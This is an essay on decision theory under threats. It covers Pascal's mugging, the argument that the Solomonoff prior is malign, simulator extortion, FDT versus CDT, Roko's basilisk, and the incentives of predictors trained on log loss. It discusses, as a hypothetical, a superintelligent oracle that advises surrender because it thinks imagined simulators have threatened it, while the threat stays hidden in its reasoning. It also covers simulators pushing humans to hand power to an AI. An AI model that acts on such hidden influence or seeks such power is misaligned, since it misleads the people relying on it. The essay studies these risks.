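In all these cases somebody has actually made a threat or a commitment, and the target has to judge how likely he is to carry it out. Since the critical risk is the target's loss from yielding divided by the threatened harm, a threatener who can name any harm he likes needs almost no credibility. By the same reasoning, in the extreme case, the target may yield to a threatener she has only imagined.

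### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger asks for five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. He offers no evidence. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers, and each added arrow repeats the previous operation. 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still, but takes only six characters to write.

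The target can't dismiss the story as too silly to consider if she uses one of the usual formal versions of Occam's razor. These base a hypothesis's probability on the length of the shortest program that computes it, and ignore the program's running time and memory use. A common rule halves the probability for every extra bit. Suppose the stranger's story takes 1,000 bits and the number of victims another 50. The probability is then 2⁻¹⁰⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10³¹⁶. If the target values $5 at a billionth of a life, her critical risk is a billionth divided by the number of victims. Even 3↑↑4 victims, a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, would put the critical risk far below 1 in 10³¹⁶, so she should pay. If she hesitates, the stranger can add another arrow, which lengthens the story by only a few bits and multiplies the harm by far more than it reduces the probability.

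She might answer that he could just as well be planning to kill all those people if she *does* pay. If both possibilities were equally likely, they would cancel out. But he has said he will kill them if she doesn't pay, which presumably makes that possibility slightly more likely, and with so many lives at stake, a slight difference in probability is enough to favor paying.

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), the mugger makes Pascal an offer instead of a threat, and says his own powers are "strictly finite". Pascal hands over his wallet. Blaise Pascal's original wager promised believers in God an infinite reward, so a sceptic could dismiss it by refusing to reason about infinities, but that objection doesn't apply to the mugger's finite offer.

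One repair is to limit utility. If nothing could be more than a trillion times as bad for the target as losing $5, her critical risk never falls below one in a trillion, and she can refuse a mugger whose threat she thinks is less likely than that. But near the limit she hardly cares how many more people die. Robin Hanson proposed changing the probability instead. If the fate of 3↑↑↑↑3 people depends on one person's wallet, almost none of those involved can be that person, so the target should think it correspondingly unlikely that she is. This "leverage penalty" divides the probability by the number of people at stake, so the mugger can't increase the expected harm by naming a larger number. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might apply to such hypotheses even when they are probable enough to take seriously.

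The mugger has only drawn attention to a hypothesis that had some probability before he spoke. In 2007 Peter de Blanc proved that every act has undefined expected utility for an agent who gives every computable hypothesis some probability and whose utilities are unbounded and depend on what she perceives.

### The Solomonoff prior

The mugger tells his target what he wants. But if nobody has made a demand, then for every imaginable being who would punish her for refusing to do something, there is another who would punish her for doing it. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how a preference for simple hypotheses might break this tie.

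His argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, which gives a probability to every finite string of symbols. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets it out as follows. Take every program that prints a string when run without input, and give each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The weight of a string *x* is the total weight of the programs that print it:

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*), summed over every program *p* that prints *x*

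We predict what comes after 0101 by comparing the weights of 01010 and 01011. If the first came from a single program of 100 bits and the second from a single program of 103 bits, the next symbol would be eight times as likely to be 0 as 1.

The Solomonoff prior appeals to theorists because its total error on any computable sequence, in bits, is at most about the length of the shortest program that generates it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) lists two well-known problems: the weights depend on the programming language used to measure length, and no computer can calculate them. The weights also don't depend on running time, so a program that simulates a galaxy for a billion years can outweigh a quick program that is a few bits longer.

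### Agents inside the prior

Suppose people use this prior to predict what a person will type, and will base an important decision on the answer. Xu considers four programs that could make the prediction. The first simulates the person and her surroundings, the second the whole Earth, and the third the whole universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours.

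It isn't obvious which of these is the shortest. The laws and starting conditions of a universe may take fewer bits than a description of one room, but the program then has to find the typist among everything else in that universe. Xu uses an invented programming language to explain why the detour through another universe might not be wasteful. In this language, every letter has to be typed ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is to put an ordinary one in quotation marks, then add the one command that runs it, typing each letter of that command ten times.

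The other universe could be very simple. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern from which intelligent life could evolve, and an instruction for reading one cell at intervals would take about 16 bytes, and allows a range of 10 to 1,000. Describing a situation in which somebody uses this prior for an important decision would take perhaps a million bytes. Every program that fits the observations has to be at least that long, so a few hundred bytes for an extra universe would add little to its length.

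Agents who evolved in such a universe could work out its laws, notice how simple they are, and realise that whatever a short program reads from their universe counts towards the prior. If they care about what happens in other universes, they would have a reason to control the places such a program is most likely to read. They simulate other civilisations, look for those that use the prior to make important decisions, and write out accurate predictions of what those civilisations will observe. This accuracy keeps the weight of their universe high as programs that predict badly are ruled out. When one of those important decisions arrives, they write a false prediction that suits them. The program doesn't need to be any longer to produce this deception, because the agents think of it themselves.

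The agents have a further advantage, which Christiano calls the anthropic update. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* explains that they can take into account that somebody is feeding the sequence into a predictor that uses a specific prior. They therefore don't need to predict well for unimportant decisions, or for civilisations whose programming language makes the agents' universe long to describe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable language, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on these cases, the agents multiply their weight where it matters by 10⁹ to 10¹², which is equivalent to 30 to 40 bits.

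### Punishment by a simulator

The argument so far concerns false predictions, but *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a version that involves a threat. An agent in a universe called Predictoria uses the Solomonoff prior. The inhabitants of Adversaria, a simple universe, run many simulations of Predictoria and intervene in them just after important decisions. If the agent suspects she is in one of these simulations and has some idea what its makers would punish, she has a reason to obey them.

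A decision-maker can face a threatening hypothesis, under which disobeying some party, such as the simulators of her world, would bring great harm, even if she has never observed or heard from any such party. This hypothesis describes a threat in the strict sense, because the simulators would have no reason to punish anybody if decision-makers never considered the possibility of punishment.

Wyeth compares this to an argument for God's existence aimed at someone who thinks of the mind as separate from the physical world. According to the argument, she might have been a rock, and yet she thinks, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in her because she resembles Him. She had therefore better work out what He wants, in case He overturns the natural order to punish her.

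### An oracle that advises surrender

In November 2024, Matolcsi published a more general version of the argument that doesn't depend on the Solomonoff prior. It is one of several versions collected on LessWrong's forum page *Malign Prior Arguments*. In Matolcsi's scenario, humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly tries to predict what people will observe. A neighbouring alien civilisation is demanding territory. People ask the oracle how likely it is that, if they go to war, their President will approve ten years later of how they handled the crisis. They ask the same question about giving in.

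The oracle reasons that, by any normal calculation, the humans would win the war, and that the aliens' demands are burdensome and unjust. But a simulation containing only an oracle and its observations would take little computing power to run. There could be millions of simulated decisions for every real one of this importance, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation.

The oracle then considers why anyone would run such a simulation. A natural motive is to influence real oracles, which will go through the same reasoning and conclude that they are probably simulated. The oracle judges that human values are less common among civilisations than the aliens' values, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. They would therefore show the oracle a disapproving President if it had recommended war, and an approving one if it had recommended surrender. The oracle reports that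 surrender is more likely to win approval.

The humans hand over the border planets. A farmer there, whose family the aliens are enslaving, asks why anyone who only wanted to influence the oracle would simulate a poor farmer's life in such detail. The oracle answers that this would be a good point if the farmer existed beyond the one sentence it has heard from him.

The humans see only the oracle's forecast that war will turn out badly, which they take as a warning. The threat that produced the forecast stays hidden in the oracle's reasoning. (What a system trained only to predict would actually do is a separate question.) Matolcsi adds that all possible simulators share an interest in persuading people to hand power to an AI that would work out what the simulators want and do it.

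Matolcsi thinks the humans made two mistakes. The first was to treat the oracle's probability of being in a simulation as their own, although its evidence differs from theirs, as the farmer noticed. The second, which Matolcsi considers more serious, was to ask for a probability when they needed an expected value. Suppose only one such decision in a million is real, but the real one determines the fate of a billion times as much as any simulation contains. The real decision matters a thousand times as much as all the simulated ones together, so people should act as if they were in the real world. This fix doesn't help if the simulators can reward or punish people outside the simulation on a similar scale.

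### Do simulators have predictable wishes?

Matolcsi's oracle had to guess what the simulators wanted, and Matolcsi concedes that it could have guessed the opposite. A commenter on Wyeth's post argued that an agent can't learn anything about the values of other civilisations just from being in a simulation, because a hypothesis that allows for every possible simulator predicts nothing in particular. Similarly, Xu considers the objection that simulators with opposite aims would cancel each other out and, foreseeing this, wouldn't try.

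How much the oracle needs to know depends on how sure it is of being simulated. Suppose that in the real world the President would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of surrender with probability 0.2. Let *w* be the probability that the oracle is in a simulation, and *s* the probability that the simulators want surrender, given that they always reward what they want. The oracle predicts more approval for surrender if

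*w*(2*s* − 1) > 0.7(1 − *w*)

If *w* is one half, *s* has to be above 85%. With a million simulations for every real decision, any *s* above about 50.00004% is enough. The cancellation therefore has to be almost perfect to protect an oracle that is nearly certain it is in a simulation.

Xu gives reasons to doubt that competing universes would cancel out each other's influence. A universe whose program is 10 bits shorter than another's has about a thousand times the weight, so one simple universe might dominate, and few of its rivals may have inhabitants who care about the same decision. Even if a hundred equally weighted universes had inhabitants with different aims, they could share the influence if each group tried to exert it only 1% of the time. Wyeth lists coordination among such universes as an obstacle, but allows that their inhabitants might have enough values in common to push in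 one direction.

### The cost of finding the observer

A hypothesis has to specify a location in the universe as well as the universe itself. In a reply that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai, the originator of updateless decision theory, argued that this need not count against simulations. He imagines that Adversaria has the same laws of physics as Predictoria and physically builds a trillion copies of Predictoria. A program for one of the copies specifies those laws, Adversaria's starting conditions and a location in Adversaria. If that takes about as many bits as describing the original, each copy has about the same weight as the original, and together the copies far outweigh it.

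But the number of copies alone can't do this. The weights of all the locations in a universe add up to at most 1, so even a trillion copies can at best eliminate the penalty for locating one. A program must also be able to pick out the right observer more easily in Adversaria.

Wyeth at first thought it had none, since a program that goes through Adversaria still has to say which planet in Predictoria to look at. But the simulators would only bother with decision-makers, whereas a program that describes Predictoria directly has to distinguish the agent from the inside of every star and every cloud of dust. Let *A* be the bits needed to describe Adversaria and find its simulations, *g* the bits needed to find the agent among everything in Predictoria, and *h* the bits needed to find her among the decision-makers whom Adversaria simulates. Leaving out the description of Predictoria, which both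 programs need, the simulation has more weight if

*A* + *h* < *g*

Suppose *g* is 500 and *h* is 100. If *A* is 300, the simulation is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as probable as the direct hypothesis. If *A* is 450, it is about 10¹⁵ times less probable. Nobody knows the real figures, and a moderate error in any of them reverses the conclusion.

A person wouldn't count all of *g* against the direct hypothesis. She knows that anything making predictions about a universe is part of it, so she isn't surprised to find herself in a brain instead of a dust cloud. The Solomonoff prior doesn't include this assumption, and this partly changed Wyeth's mind. Wyeth had thought that if the prior gave simulators serious weight, people should too, in which case the agent would have a correct belief and nobody would be attacking her. After conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat, Wyeth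 came to think that the prior might favour Adversaria because of a mistake that simulators could exploit.

One reviewer of Xu's post thinks the problem extends well beyond this prior, to any agent that prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can reason well enough about what other universes contain. Such an agent wants to know why it is itself and not someone else, and a simulator with a special interest in it would be a very good explanation.

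The simulators can't see which part of their universe a program reads. Christiano argues that they only have to do better than the alternatives. A camera on Earth is also a strange thing for a program to read, and nobody built it to be easy to find, whereas the simulators can write their predictions in many places at once.

### What ordinary experience shows

Each time an important decision passes without a miracle, hypotheses that predicted an intervention lose weight. Wyeth adds that a program that predicts an intervention has to specify when it happens. There are fewer than 2ⁿ descriptions shorter than *n* bits, so moments with short descriptions become rarer over time. An agent in Predictoria should therefore eventually learn that nobody will intervene.

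That may take a very long time. Suppose the simulation starts out a million times as probable as the real world, and that the intervention is equally likely to follow any one of the next ten decisions. After nine uneventful decisions, the simulation is still 100,000 times as probable. Dai also points out that simulators can abandon a simulation after intervening in it and start another from an up-to-date copy of the undisturbed world, so the total weight of their simulations need not fall.

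Experience is even less informative about threats, as a comment on Wyeth's post points out. An agent who obeys in the hope of a reward finds out whether it arrives, but one who obeys out of fear never learns what would have happened if she had refused.

Another commenter defended the prior by citing the limit on its total error, which also holds for a computable version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. But the simulators may need only one mistake, and the limit allows many. If the best program is 500 bits long, the total error is at most about 500 bits. Giving a probability of 1 in 1,000 to what actually happens adds about 10 bits of error, so the limit allows about 50 such mistakes.

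### Why Wyeth still has doubts

Wyeth thinks the argument isn't obviously flawed, but that it requires many assumptions about Adversaria. Adversaria has to be simple, yet intelligent life has to evolve there. If its program specified intelligence directly, a shorter program could use that specification to find the agent in Predictoria. Life probably has to appear early, since a very late moment may take many bits to specify. The inhabitants need enormous computing power, and they have to want to use it on universes they can never reach, though Wyeth suspects that wanting this is a philosophical mistake. The agent in Predictoria also has to understand Adversaria well enough to guess what its inhabitants want.

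The argument can survive a long list of requirements. A requirement that only one simple universe in a thousand meets uses up 10 bits of the simulators' advantage, so five of them would use up only half of a 100-bit advantage. But a requirement that no computable universe could meet would defeat the argument, and there may be one. Nobody in a computable universe can calculate the Solomonoff prior or exactly simulate someone who uses it. The simulators could only study agents who use an approximation, and any approximation that gives answers in reasonable time has to limit long-running programs, including those in which whole civilisations evolve. However, the simulators might get by with rough knowledge, just as an expert adviser can guess whom a government will trust without simulating it.

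Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", partly because any robot we could build would have to use an approximation, and the argument may or may not apply to that. Xu also says the problem might not matter in the real world, since the prior is so hard to compute.

A small probability doesn't justify ignoring the threat if the target has unbounded utilities, though. If a simulation with a punishing maker is 10¹⁵ times less probable than the real world, she should still meet any demand if complying is less than a 10¹⁵th as bad for her as the threatened harm. Hypotheses only a few bits longer can describe far worse punishments, just as the mugger could always add another arrow to his number. She needs either a limit on her utilities or a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on how probable the simulators are.

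## Arguments for and against ignoring threatening hypotheses

The simulators' own incentives may supply such a reason. They would punish disobedience only to influence decisions, and they can't influence someone who ignores them. In the discussion below *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one participant refuses on these grounds to do what simulators want, and suspects that the whole problem has more to do with decision theory than with beliefs. Spelled out, the argument is:

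1. Simulators spend resources on threatening a target only if doing so changes what she does.
2. They find out what she would do by computing her decision procedure, or something close to it.
3. Her procedure ignores threats of this kind.
4. So they find that threatening her would gain them nothing, and they never begin.

Fiona, who follows functional decision theory (FDT), reasons the same way about blackmail. But a blackmailer's target can receive a letter that her policy was supposed to prevent, and continuing to refuse then looks foolish. Someone who merely considers a threatening hypothesis has no evidence that her policy has failed.

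Obeying a hypothesis is also more wasteful than paying a blackmailer. A payer loses nothing until somebody writes to her, whereas someone who obeys imagined simulators bears the cost whether or not they exist. If obeying costs *C*, the punishment is *H*, and *r* is the probability that simulators would punish her given that she is a refuser, refusing is the better policy as long as

*r* < *C* / *H*

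The right-hand side is again the critical risk, but *r* can be far smaller than the probability that simulators would threaten someone who yields. Suppose that probability is 10⁻¹⁵, and simulators mistake one refuser in a billion for a yielder. Then *r* is 10⁻²⁴, and she should refuse unless the punishment is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as obeying. Without the policy argument, the limit would be 10¹⁵ times.

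If the simulators never made mistakes, *r* would be 0 and she could refuse a threat of any finite punishment. But they probably have to rely on an approximation of her, so some errors remain, and it is always possible to imagine a larger punishment. The policy argument therefore lets her refuse far larger threats, but not all of them, so a target with unbounded utilities is still vulnerable.

A further reason to refuse is that the threat may not be credible. When a racketeer spares a stubborn shopkeeper, the other shopkeepers find out and fear him less, but no decision-maker in another universe sees simulators skip a punishment. The simulators want real decision-makers to expect punishment, and actually punishing anyone helps only if those decision-makers can work out what the simulators really do. Few people could, but a superintelligent oracle might. Better reasoners are therefore more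 exposed to such threats, and an agent has some reason not to think about the simulators in much detail.

### Where the agent gets its beliefs

The main objection in the same discussion is that this reasoning requires an agent to believe that simulators exist, that they would check its policy, and that they would leave refusers alone. Those beliefs come from its prior, which the simulators are supposed to have corrupted.

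The defender of the policy argument answered that the claim was narrower than that. The defender said that different decision theories will run into different problems with the Solomonoff prior, and was quite willing to believe that agents following causal or evidential decision theory (CDT or EDT) are vulnerable. The critic replied that if an agent is being manipulated through its beliefs, its decision theory makes no difference.

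The defender then pointed out that an agent's model of the world includes a rough model of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who reasons like Fiona will think it very unlikely that the predictor expects her to take both boxes, because she knows she wouldn't. Her knowledge of how she decides changes which world she expects to be in. Similarly, a refuser should think she is unlikely to be in a simulation whose makers only simulate people they can influence.

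This didn't satisfy the critic, who said that malign agents in a prior don't feel like malign agents to whoever has the prior: "They're just beliefs about the way the world is." An agent can't disregard its beliefs on the grounds that they are meant to harm it, because that judgment would be another belief.

To make the idea more exact, the defender defined a simulator as malign towards an agent if, given everything the agent has observed, the world in which the simulator produces those observations is more probable than the real one. The defender argued that the simulator will only run the simulation if it expects to gain influence. So if we suppose that the agent's procedure takes no account of the simulation, the probability of the simulated world falls to 0, and the real world is more probable. The critic didn't understand what "takes no account of" meant, because an agent choosing an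 action has to trust its own model. The defender admitted that nobody has formalised this kind of supposition, which functional decision theory (FDT) also relies on.

By the end, the defender and the critic were picturing different situations. The defender imagined an agent going about her day when it occurs to her that an evil demon might be simulating her and might punish her next action. The critic proposed instead an agent whose black-box model suddenly starts to predict that most of the available actions will lead to an enormous loss. The predictions include no explanation and no mention of a demon.

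The policy argument seems right about the first agent. She can see that the harm would come from someone who wants to influence her, so she can apply the counterfactual test and refuse. The second agent can't apply the test because she has only a forecast, which looks the same whether it comes from a threat or from a bridge that is about to break. If she ignored every unexplained forecast of disaster, she would also ignore true warnings. The people who consulted Matolcsi's oracle were in the second agent's position.

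The defender can reply to the second case that if she is a refuser, and simulators check for this, there should be hardly any simulations of her for the forecast to come from. So when such a forecast appears, she should instead suspect a natural danger, a fault in the model, or simulators who threaten everyone. But refusing doesn't discourage any of these. Fiona is in the same position when she gets a letter from a nearly perfect blackmailer, because the most likely explanation is that he writes to everybody.

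### Threats that cost nothing

How many simulators threaten everybody depends partly on the resources a threat takes. The first premise assumes that they save resources by leaving refusers alone. Matolcsi's simulators need only simulate an oracle and what it observes, which takes few resources, and they stand to gain whole planets. Suppose a threat takes a trillionth of the resources they would gain from obedience. They then gain more than they spend, on average, if the target has more than one chance in a trillion of yielding. To make the threat a net loss, the target would have to refuse more reliably than that, and the simulators would have to know it.

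In the extreme case where threats take no resources to make, simulators, like the extortionist who mails a million addresses, don't need to find out who yields. A refuser is then as likely to face punishment as anyone else, so the policy argument gives her no extra protection. She must again ask whether the probability of such simulators exceeds her critical risk.

However, computing power that simulators use on one target isn't available for another. If their computing power is limited, they will do best to start with the people most likely to give in, and someone with a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving in will be among the last they target. That protects her as long as there are enough easier targets to use up the computing power. It would stop protecting her if nearly everyone refused, although simulators would then gain so little from threats that they might use their computers for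 something else.

### Offers from simulators

Ignoring simulators altogether would also mean rejecting good bargains. Matolcsi would welcome deals with simulators on reasonable terms. For example, a civilisation might reward anyone in its simulations who protects a weaker species, and run ten simulations for each real decision. Suppose the target loses 3 units of value by protecting the species in the real world and nothing by doing so in a simulation, and each reward is worth 1 unit. If she cares about her simulated copies as much as herself, a policy of protecting the species gains her 10 units and loses her 3.

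An agent that compares whole policies can accept the offer and reject a threat made in its place without a special rule. Accepting the offer is worth 7 more than ignoring it. If the simulators had instead threatened to punish people who didn't protect the species, the agent would lose 3 by obeying and almost nothing by ignoring the threat, provided the simulators leave refusers alone.

Threats are harder to tell from offers for someone inside a simulation. Suppose the simulation's makers will switch it off unless she obeys. Compared with the life she expected to lead, this is a threat. But the makers would never have created her if they couldn't influence anyone, and compared with never existing, they are offering her extra life. Using what would have happened without the other party as the baseline worked fairly well for racketeers, but here she wouldn't exist in that baseline.

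Even a genuine offer can be a bad deal if the target's prior is wrong. A participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post described malign simulators as people who propose unfair trades. Suppose the Solomonoff prior gives the simulators' universe far too much weight because its program is a few bits shorter. A target who trusts the prior might give up her whole universe for a small share of theirs, because theirs seems much more real. The simulators have a better prior and know the trade favors them. If her prior overweights their universe a thousandfold, a reward that seems worth slightly more than what she gives up is really worth about a thousandth of it.

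The participant thought this could happen with any prior that is wrong by a few orders of magnitude. The reply was that if the mistake is giving simulations too much weight, an agent can use a prior that gives them less. The participant eventually agreed that actual AI systems and people were probably safe, and remained worried only about idealised agents.

### Do opposite threats cancel?

A more common reason for ignoring imagined punishers is that their opposite demands cancel out. This argument doesn't require the target to have any particular policy, but, as with the oracle, the demands must balance almost perfectly if she is nearly sure that she is in a simulation. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a reply from Wei Dai, who expects different simulators to push in many directions but says that people in Predictoria would have strong reasons to study how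 those pushes are distributed instead of assuming that they cancel.

Matolcsi also answers that it would suit every simulator to demand that humans hand power to an AI that serves simulators in general. If a hundred equally weighted groups of simulators each want something different, only one group backs a demand made on its behalf, while all hundred back the demand for this AI, although each can expect only a hundredth of what the AI controls.

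Some civilisations might hate extortion through simulations, perhaps because they fear becoming victims, and they could run simulations that punish anyone who hands power over. Others might oppose it because they share enough human values to prefer that humans keep control. But Matolcsi's answer does show that a target can't assume the opposing simulations cancel out just because she doesn't know who the simulators are. She would need to estimate how much computing power each side has and how much of it they would use on her, and nobody knows how to do that.

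### Weighting by stakes

Matolcsi's remedy for the oracle is to weight each place where it might be by how much its choice matters there. A target can do the same, even if she is almost certain that she is in a simulation. Suppose she gives 99.9% credence to being in one of many simulations, where her choice affects 1 unit of value, and 0.1% to being in the unsimulated base world, where it affects 1,000,000 units. The base world then gets about 1,000 times as much weight in her decision as the simulations do.

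| Where she might be | Credence | What her choice affects | Credence × stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulation | 99.9% | 1 | 0.999 |
| The base world | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The base world carries about 1,000 times the weight. If surrendering would gain her 1 in a simulation and lose her 1,000,000 in the base world, she expects to lose about 999 by surrendering, so she should refuse.

This is ordinary expected utility reasoning. It looks surprising only because people tend to act on whichever possibility they think most likely. Matolcsi gives an example in which a possibility's likelihood has little bearing on what to do. Someone might think he is quite probably in a brief simulation that will end with a message of thanks in the sky. He should still turn down a friend's offer to bet $100 on it, because if he wins, the world is about to end and he will have no time to spend the money.

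The method protects the decisions that simulators most want to influence. When a choice determines the future of a galaxy, the high stakes give simulators a reason to influence it, but they also give the base world a lot of weight. Someone deciding what to have for lunch gets less protection, though simulators have little reason to influence that decision. If her choice affects 10 units in the base world, and she has 0.1% credence that she is there, the base world gets a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.999 for the simulations.

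The remedy fails when simulators can reward or punish people outside the simulation. In the example, she should surrender if the reward is worth more than about 1,001 units to her. If her 99.9% credence comes from there being 999 simulations for each real decision, the simulators have to give about 1,001 units in each simulation to reach that threshold. The total is 1,000,000 units, exactly what they are asking her to give up. Matolcsi considers a promise on this scale a fair deal and sees no reason why it shouldn't influence her.

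But that reassurance doesn't extend to threats. A simulator who promises a galaxy has to give up a galaxy, whereas the resources needed to make somebody suffer may have little to do with how bad the suffering is. If a punishment that takes an hour of computing is as bad for the target as losing 1,001 units, a simulator can reach the threshold with very little computing. Weighting by stakes therefore stops simulators from getting her to obey with small incentives, but she still needs a policy of refusing to give in to threats of severe punishment.

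It also assumes that she cares about what happens to the world. Someone who cares only about her own future may have as much to lose in a simulation as in the base world. If so, both rows of the table have the same stakes, and the 99.9% determines which choice is better for her.

### Causal decision theory inside a simulation

CDT agents might seem immune to such threats, because they consider only what their acts cause, and their acts cause nothing in another universe. One participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post said that a CDT agent will "pay rent" only to the universe it believes it is in.

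Another participant called this immunity an enormous misconception. In the participant's example, a CDT agent can accurately simulate alien civilisations and discovers that they typically make a provable promise to run trillions of simulations of him and reward him immensely in each one for doing what they want. He works out that 99.9% of his copies are in such simulations, so he is probably in one. If he is, his obedience causes the reward in the ordinary way, just as work leads to wages, so under CDT he should obey. People in another universe have therefore influenced him, even though he isn't trying to influence anyone in another universe.

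Threats work in the same way. Carl, the CDT agent who paid the blackmailer, can't use the policy argument, because when he imagines refusing he holds fixed everything upstream of his choice, including whether someone has built a simulation and put him in it. He yields if the probability that he is in one, and that it punishes disobedience, is above his critical risk. At 99.9%, he would meet almost any demand less bad than the punishment. (He can weight by stakes as well as anyone, so if he cares about the world, a decision with enough riding on it in the base world will still make him refuse.)

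The first participant hoped that experience would correct him. But if the demand is to do something irreversible, such as handing over all power, he would learn of his mistake too late.

CDT agents can also come to agree with Fiona if they suspect they are in a simulation. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a reliable predictor almost has to be a reliable simulator, because if the predictor couldn't simulate some process inside an agent, the agent could use that process to make unpredictable choices. So an agent facing Newcomb's problem should take seriously the possibility that it is the simulation, which the predictor runs before deciding what to put in the closed box. If it is, its choice causes the prediction.

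Suppose Carl thinks there is a 50% chance that he is the simulation, and he cares only about how much money the real Carl gets. He also thinks the real Carl is equally likely to make either choice and that, if he himself is real, there is a 50% chance that the closed box contains $1,000,000. Taking only the closed box then gives the real Carl an expected $750,250, while taking both gives $250,750, so Carl takes only the closed box. The essay reaches a similar result for counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a coin. On one outcome it asks for $100, and on the other it pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would have handed over the $100. If the predictor runs a simulation only when the $1,000,000 is on offer, paying is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $100, or $499,950.

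Some commenters objected that an agent who accepts this is no longer following CDT. Others replied that the simulated choice comes before the prediction, so no causation runs backward in time. On their view, Carl just doesn't know which of two people he is, as someone might know he descends from a famous person but not whether he is the grandchild or the great-grandchild. The essay concedes that a simulated agent might not care about its real counterpart.

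The same method doesn't make Carl refuse in Mechanical Blackmail, though. If he refuses, there is a 50% chance that he is the simulation and has saved the real Carl from getting the letter, and a 50% chance that he is real and has just lost $1,000,000, for an average loss of $500,000. If he pays as the simulation, the real Carl gets the letter and is equally likely to pay or refuse, so the real Carl loses $500,500 on average. If he pays as the real Carl, he loses $1,000. The average loss from paying is $250,750, so he pays. He would refuse only if he were at least about 99.9% sure that his counterpart would refuse too. Fiona doesn't need to be this sure, because she treats the simulated and real choices as one output of the same procedure.

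### Roko's basilisk

The best-known threatening hypothesis is Roko's basilisk. In 2010, a forum user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known that it could exist but hadn't helped to create it. If they had died, it could simulate them and punish the simulations. Nobody has made this threat, but someone who takes the hypothesis seriously might feel that she ought to help create the AI.

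The prospect of punishment by the AI counts as a threat in the strict sense, because the AI would have no reason to punish people if that prospect could never have influenced them. It is also a poor threat, because people have already helped or not by the time the AI exists. Punishing them then gains the AI nothing, so an AI that followed causal decision theory would have no reason to do it.

An AI that chose policies might have a reason to punish people, but only if their past decisions depended on its policy, which would require them to predict that policy accurately. Someone who has read a few paragraphs about a machine that nobody has designed can't tell whether it would punish her, so she would behave the same way whether or not it would. If the AI knows this, it has nothing to gain from punishing. Hardly anyone helps to build AI out of fear of the basilisk anyway, and the fewer people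 do, the less the AI could gain from such a policy.

The hypothesis also requires several unlikely things to all be true. Enough information about the person has to survive for the AI to recreate her. Someone has to build an AI that is inclined to carry out threats of this sort, and the AI has to conclude that doing so is the best use of its resources. If each of these has a probability of one in a thousand given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is one in a billion. She would also have to weigh this against the chance of an AI that punishes people for having helped, since she has no more evidence about that AI than about the first.

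A policy of ignoring the basilisk is therefore easier to defend than one of refusing a blackmailer who has studied his target. The defense is weaker for someone who can't stop thinking about the basilisk, because other people's indifference doesn't fully protect her. The AI leaves people alone because they don't obey, so a person who has resolved to obey if the argument seems good enough becomes one of the few it might be worth threatening.

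## What training on prediction alone rewards

Someone who can't stop thinking about the basilisk can still decide not to obey it. An AI system in the same position would do whatever its training had disposed it to do. The simplest kind of training to analyse rewards only accurate prediction. From here on, "predictor" means a system trained this way, not a blackmailer who forecasts what his target will do.

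### Why honest forecasts score best

The usual score for a predictor is log loss. If the predictor gives an event probability *q*, its loss is −ln *q* when the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) when it doesn't. A 90% forecast therefore has a loss of 0.11 nats if the event happens and 2.3 nats if it doesn't. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the predictor's actual credence in the event is *p*. If it reports *q*, it expects to lose

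−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of this expression is −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. By its own lights, then, the predictor does best to report what it believes. Any other report adds an expected loss of

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Matolcsi's oracle advised surrender because it thought it was in a simulation whose makers favoured the aliens. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the real President would come to disapprove of going to war, that the simulators would always show disapproval, and that the oracle assigns a probability of 5/9 to being in their simulation. Its credence in disapproval is 5/9 × 1 + 4/9 × 0.1, or 0.6. To avoid serving the simulators, it could report 0.1, as if they didn't exist. But its expected loss is 0.67 nats if it reports 0.6 and 1.42 if it reports 0.1, so defying them raises its expected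 loss by about 0.75 nats. Nothing in the score offsets this increase, because the score doesn't count lost planets.

The score also doesn't depend on why an event happens. A forecast that a bridge will break and a forecast that a racketeer will burn down a shop earn the same loss if they are equally accurate, so the counterfactual test for threats doesn't affect the score. Log loss rewards only accurate forecasts, such as forecasts of what will happen to people who refuse a threat, and gives a predictor no reason to refuse or yield to one.

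### Three ways to change the answer

That conclusion assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose instead that the simulators check what the predictor would report and leave it alone if the answer is 0.1. The predictor can then expect to be in the real world if it reports 0.1, and its expected loss there is only 0.33 nats. A predictor that chose its policy by total loss, much as Fiona chooses hers by total utility, would ignore the simulators.

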